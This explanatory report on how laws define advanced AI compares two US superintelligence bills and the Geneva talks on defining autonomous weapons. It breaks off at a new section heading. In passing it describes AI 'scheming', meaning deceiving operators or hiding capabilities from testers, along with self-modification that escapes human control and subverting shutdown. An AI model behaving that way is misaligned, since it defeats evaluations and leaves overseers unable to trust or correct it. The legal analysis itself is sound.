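# Testing whether an AI system meets a legal definition of advanced AI

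## How do laws and bills define advanced AI?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has no settled legal meaning. Legislators have mostly defined it either by the amount of computation used to build a system or by what the system can do, such as work for long periods on its own, equal or outdo people at most mental tasks, or change itself in ways that could escape human control. Two bills in the United States Congress use both methods and call the highest level of AI "artificial superintelligence".

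The wording of a definition can determine whether a company must hand its code to a government department, or commits a crime simply by keeping its system. Somebody therefore has to find out whether a given system meets the definition, and where the definition concerns ability, the obvious way is to test the system. AI developers, government institutes and independent groups already run many such tests, though they designed most of them for purposes other than applying a statute.

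### Definitions, evaluations, models and systems

A legal definition fixes a term's meaning within one law. It takes effect only through the other clauses that use the term. For example, one clause may place a duty on anyone who develops an "advanced AI system", and another may make it an offence to release one. The first thing to check is therefore where else the law uses the term, because some definitions that seem important affect little more than the contents of a report.

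The conditions in a legal definition are called criteria. A cumulative definition joins its criteria with "and", so it covers only systems that meet all of them. In an alternative definition the criteria are joined with "or", and meeting any one is enough. If both definitions use the same three criteria, a system that meets only two falls under the alternative definition but not the cumulative one.

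An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Testers give the system a set of tasks, score the results by a rule they chose beforehand, and compare the score with a threshold or with the results of people who did the same tasks. A system may be able to deceive its operators but hardly ever do it, and a law might cover either the ability or the tendency.

A model is the trained network, in practice a very large file of numbers (the "weights") that training has adjusted. A system is the model together with its tools, instructions and surrounding software. Suppose a company sells the same model in two products. The first is a chat window that answers one question at a time. The second adds software that lets the model browse the web, run code, keep notes and retry failed steps, so that it can work through a long assignment unsupervised. A criterion about working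 alone for long periods might well be true of the second product and false of the first, even though their weights are identical. A test result applies to the system that the testers actually ran, and a legal text needs to make clear whether it covers models, systems or both.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), has the more detailed capability definition. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy so that Congress could base its decisions about AI on test data.

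The bill defines an "AI system" as "a particular model, program, or tool within the field of artificial intelligence". This covers both a model and the products that a company builds on it, and the bill has no separate term for either. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that exhibits, "or can easily be modified to exhibit", all three required characteristics.

The first characteristic is that the AI can keep a device or program working "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments" in pursuit of broad objectives. The bill does not specify how many hours or days count as "long stretches", how well a system must perform to work "effectively", or how an "open-ended" environment differs from one with limits. It also does not define "autonomously", so it is unclear whether a system that pauses once a day for a person's approval, a common arrangement,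 would qualify.

The second concerns breadth. The AI enables a device or program to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance and abilities across "most domains or tasks", including tasks related to decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour. "Most" implies a total, but the bill doesn't list the domains or tasks to count. Counting domains could also give a different answer from counting tasks, since one domain, such as medicine, contains thousands of tasks. "Human" performance might mean that of an average adult, a trained professional or the best person in the world.

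The third characteristic is that the AI can allow a device or program to "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change or improve its own functions independently. The changes must be ones that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", and the clause ends with "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". Because the clause uses the words "can", "potentially", "could" and "plausibly", a system might meet it without ever having changed itself or escaped human control. A court could read the final phrase about risk as a further condition that someone must prove, or as a description of such systems.

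The words "can easily be modified to exhibit" apply to the whole list, so the definition also covers a system that lacks the characteristics today but would have them after a small change. In the example of the two products, the chat window might fall inside the definition because the same company, or a customer, could place the model in the other software in an afternoon. The bill does not specify who must find the change easy or what sort of change counts. New instructions, added tools and further training differ greatly in cost and in the skill they require.

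The term "artificial superintelligence" appears in the clauses on what the new programme must study and report. Officials would help Congress judge the potential for "controlled AI systems" to reach that level, and would develop options for preventing or managing its arrival, including "potential nationalization". The definition places no duty on any company and creates no offence, and no clause requires anyone to certify whether a particular system is artificial superintelligence.

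Developers' duties depend on a different definition, that of an "advanced artificial intelligence system", which is one whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and the total for a training run is its training compute. Developers of systems above this threshold have every duty under the programme and developers of systems below it have none, regardless of how many of the three characteristics of superintelligence their systems have. The Secretary of Energy may propose a replacement definition, but it takes effect only after a joint resolution approving it becomes law.

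The duties fall on any person who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. They can begin before training does, because the bill also covers "taking steps to initiate a training run". A covered developer must take part in the testing programme and supply material on request, which may include the code, training data, weights and details of the model's design. Nobody may deploy an advanced system without complying, and the penalty for a violation is at least $1 million a day.

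In the bill, "deploy" means to release, sell or otherwise give access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", including through open-source release. A developer that lets only its own staff use a system has not deployed it but must still take part in testing.

The first task of the testing is to collect data on how likely a system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident", which is a different target from the three characteristics. The bill lists several kinds of incident: a loss of control, a risk of weaponisation by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, a threat to critical infrastructure, a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets, and "scheming behavior". Scheming means deceiving the designers or operators, for instance by hiding true capabilities. Much of this concerns a system's tendencies and circumstances, whereas the superintelligence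 definition concerns its abilities. Scheming could also undermine the tests, since a system that hid its capabilities from its testers would produce misleading results on every other item.

The programme would open within 90 days of the bill becoming law and close after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. None of these periods has started. BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, lists the bill's last action as its referral to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day it was introduced.

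### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A year later, a second bill attached much stricter rules to the same term. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced the bill on 3 September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, described it as "forthcoming legislation" against "machines humans cannot control". They introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on other advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

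The wording of the ban changed between those two dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from the day of the announcement, gave an alternative definition with two criteria. The first covered any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of people in cognitive work across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. This is close to the second characteristic in S. 2938, but without the requirements about long operation and self-modification. The second criterion covered any system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

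The first criterion was stricter in the bill as introduced. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". The word "match", which appeared in the September summary, was dropped, so a system that is only as good as people at a wide range of work no longer counts as superintelligence.

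This brings the bill closer to common usage. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), people generally reserve "superintelligence" for AI beyond "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a level that could equal human reasoning. In terms of breadth, S. 2938 uses "superintelligence" for both levels, because its definition says "match or exceed".

The wording had also changed from "a broad range" of tasks to "most". A broad range could be far fewer than half of all tasks, while "most" suggests more than half, though the total is again unstated. In Cappelletti's account, the second criterion covers a system capable enough to plan and execute "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". Being capable of either outcome is enough to meet the criterion.

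Taken alone, these edits would make the ban narrower. But the introduced bill also contains a second prohibition that the one-page summary did not mention, and this one reaches much further. It concerns what the bill calls a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to the magazine Reason, the bill lists six of these, and a system that displays even one falls under the prohibition. The first on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The six also include:

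- circumventing restrictions to hack into computers
- giving "uplift" to (that is, materially helping with) the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions.

The two bills treat self-modification differently. In S. 2938, it counts only if it could plausibly evade human control, and only in a system that also has the other two characteristics. In S. 5493, the capacity for self-modification is a precursor and is sufficient by itself. The vague wording also differs. S. 5493 qualifies "accelerate" with "greatly" but leaves "automate" unqualified. It uses "could lead to" to link a present trait to a future system, without limiting how long the path can be or how likely it must be. The bill names recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI improves AI in a way that speeds up further improvement, only once and does not define it.

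The September summary treated dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks, more as a matter for supervision. The new agency was to monitor the most advanced systems for these capabilities and supervise the removal of any that were found. A developer that found one would have had a fault to fix, whereas under the precursor clause a system that displays a listed trait is already prohibited.

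The bill prohibits any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a precursor characteristic, whether the deployment is internal or external. An investor could therefore be liable as well as an engineer. On the face of it, a company that stores a model's weights without running them could be liable too. A system that a laboratory keeps for its own researchers counts as deployed under this bill, but not under S. 2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill.

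Penalties run up to 20 years in prison in some cases. The sponsors' summary compared this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and added a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which usually means forced dissolution. Reason, in an opinion piece critical of the bill, points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, a person is generally reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway. It could therefore be enough for a prosecutor to show that an executive knew of a serious risk that a system would have a banned trait, without showing that the executive wanted the trait or was certain of it. Test results would then be evidence of both what the system can do and what its makers knew.

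The temporary pause in S. 5493 applies to systems whose training took 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the figure in S. 2938. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (each adjustable number in the model) for each unit of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion units of text would therefore need roughly 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Its developer would have to stop work under S. 5493 but would have no duties under S. 2938.

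The pause would begin immediately and last until the new department was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, Stan reports, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Developers would also submit their plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

S. 5493 has not become law, and Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November 2026, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement. When asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred back to S. 5493.

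### Other definitions in law and in draft

Other texts define AI for different purposes, and the table sets three of them beside the two superintelligence bills.

| Text | What it defines | What follows from the definition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence act for fiscal year 2019, section 238 | "Artificial intelligence", by five alternative criteria; the first includes systems that perform tasks "without significant human oversight" | Sets the scope of AI work in the Department of Defense | Law since August 2018 |
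| S. 2604 (US) | "Artificial general intelligence" | The Secretary of Defense would set up a steering committee on it | Introduced 31 July 2025; no later action listed |
| S. 2938 (US) | "Artificial superintelligence", by three cumulative criteria; "advanced" systems, by 10^26 operations | Study of the first; testing duties and fines for developers of the second | In a Senate committee since 29 September 2025 |
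| S. 5493 (US) | "Artificial superintelligence", by two alternative criteria; six precursor characteristics; "advanced" systems, by 10^25 operations | Ban on the first two, with prison terms; pause on the third | Introduced 23 September 2026 |
| UK bill | Superintelligent AI | A ban | A bill as of September 2026 |

S. 2604 would require the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee on AGI. According to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025), the bill has not moved since its introduction. Uncertainty about what counts as AGI would matter less here than in a criminal statute, because a committee can settle its agenda as it goes along. The British bill is like S. 5493 in this respect. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports the two countries' bills together, as responses to fears that increasingly powerful systems will escape human control.

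The 2019 defence act is the only one of the five in force, and its definition is by far the widest. Its first criterion covers any artificial system that performs tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or that can learn from experience and improve when it receives data. The other four criteria cover, among other things, systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception or planning, and sets of techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task. A system needs to meet only one criterion, so a great deal of everyday software qualifies. This breadth does little harm because the definition is used to determine which research a department coordinates.

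Its phrase "without significant human oversight" resembles the third characteristic in S. 2938, "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", but the two describe different facts. The first describes how a system does its work, which depends partly on the people around it. The same program can meet the criterion in an office where nobody checks its output and fail it in one where a supervisor reviews every step. An investigator would therefore look mainly at how an organisation runs the system, and might find the answer in staffing rules and access logs. The S. 2938 phrase describes what a system might do to get past supervision that people have put in place, so applying it requires judging the system's abilities, including ones it may never have used.

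## Why have states not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is?

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. They meet under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and booby traps. They did not adopt a shared description of autonomous weapons until September 2026. This "working characterization" has no legal force, and the group adopted it only after the chair recorded how its most disputed words should be read.

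The talks on autonomous weapons are the closest precedent for laws that define AI by its abilities, because states have tried to define a weapon by what it does on its own. They have struggled to agree mainly because the definition would determine which weapons any later rules cover. A wide definition could include missile defences and guided missiles that many armed forces already rely on. If the definition is narrow, the rules could cover only machines that nobody has built or would want to build.

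### Twelve years of talks

The CCW's members agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings of experts, which took place each spring from 2014 to 2016. A formal Group of Governmental Experts replaced them in 2017. Despite the name, most of the speakers are diplomats and military lawyers who state their governments' positions. The CCW works by consensus, so a single member can block any text, including a definition.

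In 2023 the members gave the group the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could therefore be a binding treaty or a political declaration. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group worked from a "rolling text", a draft recording provisional rough consensus. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced the draft in 2024 and revised it from session to session.

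The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) judged that more than a decade of talks had achieved little. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, wrote that international forums still had no agreed definition. But support for moving to negotiations was growing. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number above 70.

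The group adopted its final report late on 4 September 2026, the last day of its mandate. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) announced that all 128 states parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons, but EJIL: Talk!'s article on the adopted wording, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" At a preparatory meeting the week after the report was adopted, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

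The report then went to the CCW's Review Conference, which ended early on 21 November. The conference told the experts to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument whose legal force remains undecided. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) gives two contrasting accounts of the outcome. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting. The news service Swissinfo reported that nearly 100 countries had wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, and that the United States was among the countries that opposed it.

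### The rival definitions and who benefits from them

The United States has had a working definition since 2012, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It covers weapon systems that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. The Congressional Research Service explains that the definition depends on the operator's role in choosing targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple machine can therefore meet the definition while a very advanced one does not.

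The directive has a separate category for "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), this category includes certain "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves to a target that a person has identified. The United States thus keeps a large class of guided weapons out of its strictest category. It can also define the rest fairly widely, because the directive bans nothing and mainly requires senior officials to review certain weapons before the armed forces develop or field them.

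*So Just What Is a Killer Robot* reports that the philosopher Heather Roff objected that the definition's terms "select" and "engage" are open to interpretation. Suppose a crew fires a missile at a group of ships and its seeker settles on one of them. Whether the crew or the missile "selected" the target depends on how specific a choice must be to count as selection.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses similar but wider wording, defining autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors trigger a strike when something matches a general "target profile", such as the shape of a tank or the heat of an engine. The ICRC is concerned that the user doesn't know exactly whom or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. That is also true of a landmine, and the ICRC regards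 mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons broadly but does not propose banning all of them. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting those that target people and limiting the others to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a warship, a bus carrying troops in the morning might be carrying civilians by the time a weapon finds it.

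In 2011 Britain's Ministry of Defence set a much higher bar, describing autonomous systems as capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction", with individual actions that might not be predictable. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* takes this to imply that the machine must have artificial intelligence. Under this definition, the government could truthfully say that it had no autonomous weapons and did not plan to acquire any, while still operating automated defences. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition for being out of step with those of most other governments.

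A Chinese position paper of the same year set the bar higher still, with five features that a lethal autonomous weapon would need to have:

- It carries enough of a charge, or has other means, to kill.
- No person intervenes or has control at any point during its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

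A weapon must have every feature on the list to meet the definition, as with the superintelligence definition in S. 2938, so adding an off switch would take a weapon outside it. The laws of war already forbid weapons with the fourth feature, because an attacker must distinguish between soldiers and civilians. China could therefore support a ban on using such weapons without giving up any system that its armed forces were likely to want. China's stated reason for its definition, which it repeated in 2026, is that the talks concern emerging technology and should leave out long-established weapons that other rules already cover. It has also warned that a narrow scope creates loopholes and that a wide one could hold back future technology.

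France began from a similar position but has since changed it. In 2016 it argued that a lethal autonomous weapon would have no link at all with the military chain of command, and that no such weapon yet existed. By 31 August 2026 it was defending a broad, technologically neutral characterisation, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the session. France told the group that a system qualifies if, once activated, it can identify, select and fire at a target without a person, whether or not it makes "autonomous" decisions in some deeper sense. France can accept such a broad definition because it wants the definition to carry no prohibition of its own.

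Russia's earlier papers described autonomous weapons as unmanned technical means "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without any involvement of an operator. Excluding ordnance would remove most munitions, possibly including those that circle over an area in search of a target. In 2026 Russia accepted most of the chair's functional wording but wanted it limited to weapons that kill people. It sees no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions, believes that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the laws of war, and would let each state choose its own methods of human control. If other states later secured rules that Russia does not want, a narrow definition would limit the weapons those rules covered.

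In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard compared twelve official definitions from states and from bodies such as NATO and the ICRC. They found that the definitions concentrate on different aspects of the weapons, so governments focus on different ethical and legal problems and find it harder to agree. They identified autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and purpose of use as the essential aspects. Their own definition covers machines that can identify, select or attack a target without another agent's intervention, and treats weapons aimed at people as a subset. Comparing the texts can't establish how much of the difference comes from military interests and how much from honest disagreement about what autonomy means.

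### Why many states chose a functional definition

A functional definition describes what a machine does on its own, such as selecting and engaging targets, regardless of its intelligence or design. Most states in the talks now accept this approach, including several that once wanted a higher threshold.

One attraction of a functional definition is that it avoids an argument about the nature of intelligence. An investigator applying the old British definition would need to establish that a machine understands what its commander intends. Under a functional definition, the investigator can instead ask whether anyone chose the target after the weapon was switched on. Engineers, operators and test ranges can supply the evidence needed to answer that.

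The functional approach also stays useful for longer as technology changes. Chile stressed on 31 August that the characterisation should not be restricted to systems containing AI. A weapon that uses older software to search for radar signals raises the same question about the human role as one that uses a neural network. If the definition named a technique, a manufacturer could take its weapon outside the definition by switching to another technique.

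Several states also accept wide wording because they separate the description of a weapon from the rules about it. Pakistan told the group that the paragraph sets the scope of the work and by itself neither prohibits nor permits anything. Norway added that the definition could safely include uncontroversial defensive systems, since they raise no particular concern about human control and the later rules would hardly affect them. The group's two-tier approach would ban some systems and set conditions on the design and use of others. By contrast, S. 5493, the US bill to ban superintelligence, makes it an offence to possess any system that meets its definition, so wording that covers too much does immediate harm.

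States that agreed on a functional approach still disagreed about which functions count, how precisely a person has to choose a target, and whether the weapon must be able to kill.

### What the 2025 and 2026 drafts changed

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". It had to be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still met this description even if an operator had set its target parameters, and even if a particular use damaged objects without killing anybody.

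The chair revised this in June 2026, and the July draft report carried the new wording as paragraph 25. It describes the weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and functionally integrated technological components", as quoted in Sari (2026), a legal study of target selection. As before, the combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, now "without intervention by a human operating the system". Norway called the June version a marked step back, mainly because it newly excluded weapons whose specific targets people have chosen. The chair issued further suggestions in August, and UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office, lists a separate paper dated 31 August on paragraph 25 alone.

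**Identifying a target.** Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the December draft restored the word "identify" beside "select" and "engage", so a weapon must do all three to meet the definition. Norway had preferred to make identification an alternative criterion and called giving this up a big concession. S. 4697, a bill in the U.S. Congress, has a broader definition, which covers a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further intervention. Under that wording, a system that only picks out targets for a human gunner might qualify.

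South Africa wanted the text to cover weapons that can "positively" identify a target, to add certainty and strengthen accountability. Norway replied that this would exclude weapons too crude to identify anything reliably, which are more worrying than accurate ones. Positive identification makes sense as a requirement for weapons, but including it in the definition would exempt the weapons that fail it.

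The most complicated dispute was over two neighbouring sentences about how targets are chosen. One says that a weapon can still meet the definition even though a person "designs, programs or otherwise determines a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". The other excludes a weapon if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the "specific target or group of targets". Together they are meant to distinguish a weapon that searches for any tank from a missile fired at a particular tank.

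Pakistan argued that the exclusion could cancel the inclusion. Armed forces usually determine a group of targets by describing its characteristics, for example "armoured vehicles in this valley". If that description counts as a group, nearly every weapon would fall outside the definition. The chair proposed writing "specific group of targets". The ICRC preferred "group of specific targets", because a "specific group" might still mean tanks in general, and several states agreed. Russia and the chair also thought the position of "specific" mattered, but the chair warned that the ICRC's wording would make the word "group" superfluous, since each member would already be an individual target.

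States with an interest in existing missiles took the opposite position. China wanted to delete the inclusion sentence, which it feared would cover missiles fired with human involvement. The United States objected to the phrase "characteristics thereof" as unclear and redundant. Israel feared that "a set of potential targets" was too close to describing targets a person has actually chosen, and asked for "a set of characteristics of potential targets" instead. Turkey insisted on keeping the whole exclusion. The exclusion is similar in substance to the US category of semi-autonomous weapons, and both refer to specific groups of targets.

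Brazil raised a problem that rearranging those words could not fix: circumstances can change after an operator assigns a target. A missile that flies for a minute strikes in much the same circumstances its operator saw. A loitering munition, which circles over an area before it attacks, might search for its assigned target for hours or days, by which time civilians may have arrived. Brazil therefore proposed that the exclusion should apply only if people also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement". According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's session, Ireland supported the proposal, pointing out that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) found that weapons could operate for longer and over wider areas than before, though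 many loitering munitions reportedly still needed an operator to approve the strike.

On 4 September, before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair recorded an agreed interpretation of "specific group of targets", according to the United Nations transcript of the session. The phrase means a group that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people choose only a category and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system still falls under the definition. This interpretation answers Pakistan's objection but not Brazil's, because a munition sent after one identified formation could still search for it all day.

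Russia, China, the United States, India and Israel wanted the definition's main sentence to mention lethality, arguing that the group's mandate concerns lethal weapons. The American, Indian and Israeli wording, "with lethal force", could include an attack on a crewed vehicle, while Russia's "causing death to a person" seemed to require an actual death.

Norway objected that under such a rule nobody could know whether a weapon was covered until someone had fired it and seen the result. It argued that "lethal" describes at most a capacity. Austria and Panama added that the laws of war contain no category of "lethal" weapon, and those laws also protect people from injury and civilian property from damage. South Korea looked for a compromise that would add lethal force to the main sentence and keep the clause about non-lethal uses.

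States disagree over whether to define an autonomous weapon by what it is designed to do or by what it can do. India and Israel wanted to replace "can" with "designed to" in the definition. Israel argued that arms treaties commonly define weapons by design because this reflects their intended use. Norway replied that design intent is "a very fickle thing to prove", and that engineers design most weapons to produce a physical effect, which commanders then use for various purposes. Switzerland and Ireland also warned that the change would narrow the definition's scope. For example, an earlier CCW protocol defines incendiary weapons as those "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. Governments have long disputed whether this covers white phosphorus shells, which burn people severely but are designed mainly to make smoke.

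In the chair's recorded reading, "is capable of" governs everything that follows, including the manner of engagement, and a system's design purpose and primary function are irrelevant. A test can therefore contribute evidence, because testers can put a weapon on a range and see whether it finds and attacks a target unaided, without having to establish what its maker intended.

The exclusion, however, depends on what people decided before a particular attack. Suppose a drone can either search for vehicles by itself or fly to one that its crew has marked. Its abilities are the same on both missions, but the exclusion could apply only to the second. Testing the drone on a range would show what it can do, but an investigator would need mission records to find out what the crew chose.

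States disagreed about which parts of a system the definition should cover. Modern weapons often spread their functions across several units, so a radar may find the target, a computer elsewhere may choose it, and a separate launcher may fire. Russia wanted the definition to cover such arrangements as well as self-contained weapons. Israel feared that "functionally integrated" would include outside sources of information that are not really part of the weapon, and proposed "integral" components instead. The United States suggested referring to components "whose integrated functions" enable the system to act. India had a related worry about civilian research, because many components have peaceful uses.

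### Five weapons under five definitions

The definitions give very different results for real weapons. The entries below apply the ordinary meaning of the words, because no court has ruled on any of them. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects ships from incoming missiles. Iron Dome is Israel's rocket defence, which calculates where a rocket will land and directs an interceptor at the rocket. The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that searches for radar signals and dives at their source. The V2U is a Russian attack drone. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that it uses AI to search for and select targets.

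| Weapon | US directive | ICRC | UK, 2011 | China, 2018 | CCW text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmine | Outside: the directive exempts mines | Inside | Outside | Outside: it cannot learn | Doubtful: a pressure fuse hardly "identifies" anyone |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Inside, as an operator-supervised weapon | Inside | Outside | Outside: the crew can stop it | Inside, unless states later exempt it |
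| Iron Dome, operator approves each launch | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside: a person intervenes | Depends on whether it can also fire without approval |
| Harpy | Inside | Inside | Outside | Outside: it does not learn | Inside: people choose a category, not a specific radar |
| V2U, searching by itself | Inside | Inside | Outside | Outside, unless it also meets the other features | Inside |

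Nothing in the table meets the old British or Chinese definition. The landmine comes close to meeting China's, since it kills, acts alone, gives its victim no way to stop it and does not distinguish soldiers from children. It is excluded because it never learns. Excluding a weapon for being too simple makes sense if the concern is runaway machines, but much less sense if the concern is protecting civilians.

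Whether Iron Dome counts as an autonomous weapon can depend on whether a text concerns how a system is used or what it is able to do. Under the ICRC's wording, an operator who approves each launch is intervening, so Iron Dome does not count when crews run it that way. The CCW characterisation concerns what the system "is capable of". If Iron Dome has a mode that fires without approval, it could count even in a unit that never uses that mode.

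The V2U also differs from a more common kind of AI-guided drone. Many drones in the war in Ukraine have software that takes over for the last stretch, after the pilot has marked a target, so that jamming the radio link doesn't stop the attack. The directive would probably class these drones as semi-autonomous. The CCW text would exclude them if they can only follow the marked target, but would cover them if their software can switch to a new target after losing the first. An observer on the ground may not be able to tell which kind of drone has struck.

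By the mid-2010s, at least 30 countries were using defensive weapons with a human-supervised automatic mode. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen for the Stockholm institute, used open sources to record which functions each of 381 systems could perform by itself. The dataset included unarmed military robots and systems still in development. Weapons that could find and attack targets without a person already existed, and most of them were defences against missiles, rockets and other fast threats. Loitering munitions were the main offensive example.

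Open sources are limited evidence here because manufacturers may exaggerate autonomy in their advertising, and armed forces often keep the operating modes they use secret. The survey is good evidence that some deployed weapons meet a functional definition, but weaker evidence of how many do so in everyday use. Its findings also explain much of the diplomatic resistance, since a government that accepts a plain functional definition may have to admit that it has owned autonomous weapons for decades.

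### Does the definition have to come first?

Some governments have argued that states can't sensibly negotiate rules until they know which weapons the rules would cover. This concern is reasonable, because a government that accepts a ban before its scope is fixed might later find that the ban covers one of its own missiles. A precise definition also helps the officials who must carry out the rules. India sought to avoid both loopholes and a text so broad that it loses focus.

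Some states object that the search for precision can go on indefinitely. Pakistan told the group that no arms control instrument in the CCW had started from a perfect description, and that negotiation and practice refine such descriptions. Ireland called it "futile" to seek a watertight wording before negotiations, and doubted whether one exists. Cuba warned against letting characterisation become an end in itself or a way to avoid negotiating a treaty.

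Two earlier treaties support the view that states can settle a definition after negotiations begin. In May 1996 a CCW protocol defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Governments that wanted a complete ban began separate talks that October. While negotiating the Mine Ban Treaty, which they had agreed by September 1997, they dropped "primarily" from the definition and added an exemption for anti-vehicle mines fitted with devices that stop people from tampering with them.

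In February 2007 a group of states committed itself to banning cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians" before agreeing which ones those were. The exact scope of the ban was among the hardest issues up to the final conference in Dublin in May 2008. The resulting treaty exempts certain weapons with only a few submunitions, based on conditions that an inspector can check, such as the submunitions' number and weight.

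Both treaties were negotiated outside the CCW by states that already wanted a ban and did not need everyone's consent. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Under the CCW's consensus rule, a state that opposes any binding instrument can delay one by disputing the definition, and other delegations may find it hard to tell this tactic from a genuine concern about scope. The precedents show that states can draft a treaty without a final definition if they share a purpose, but the states in the autonomous weapons talks do not yet share one. Turkey joined the September consensus but insisted that the work should not become a step towards a binding treaty, while Austria wanted it to lead to one.

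The group settled on a characterisation that it can revise. Paragraph 25 leaves room for future understandings, for modifications, and for including or excluding particular types of system. Switzerland relied on this clause when it argued that the final scope should be left to negotiations the following year. Norway was also reassured by the clause but doubted that widening the scope later would be as easy as narrowing it. It said that states find it hard to move a limit once they have accepted it, so a text should start broad and gain exceptions as the rules take shape.

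## What does it take to turn a legal criterion into a test?

The CCW's description of an autonomous weapon identifies what to look for, but doesn't specify which trials to run, how many, or what result would decide whether a system fits the description. An operational definition states the criterion as a procedure, with particular tasks, a scoring method and a threshold. Some weapons treaties come close to providing such definitions for simple physical properties. Existing tests for the abilities in the American superintelligence bills fall well short of providing them.

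### From legal words to a decision

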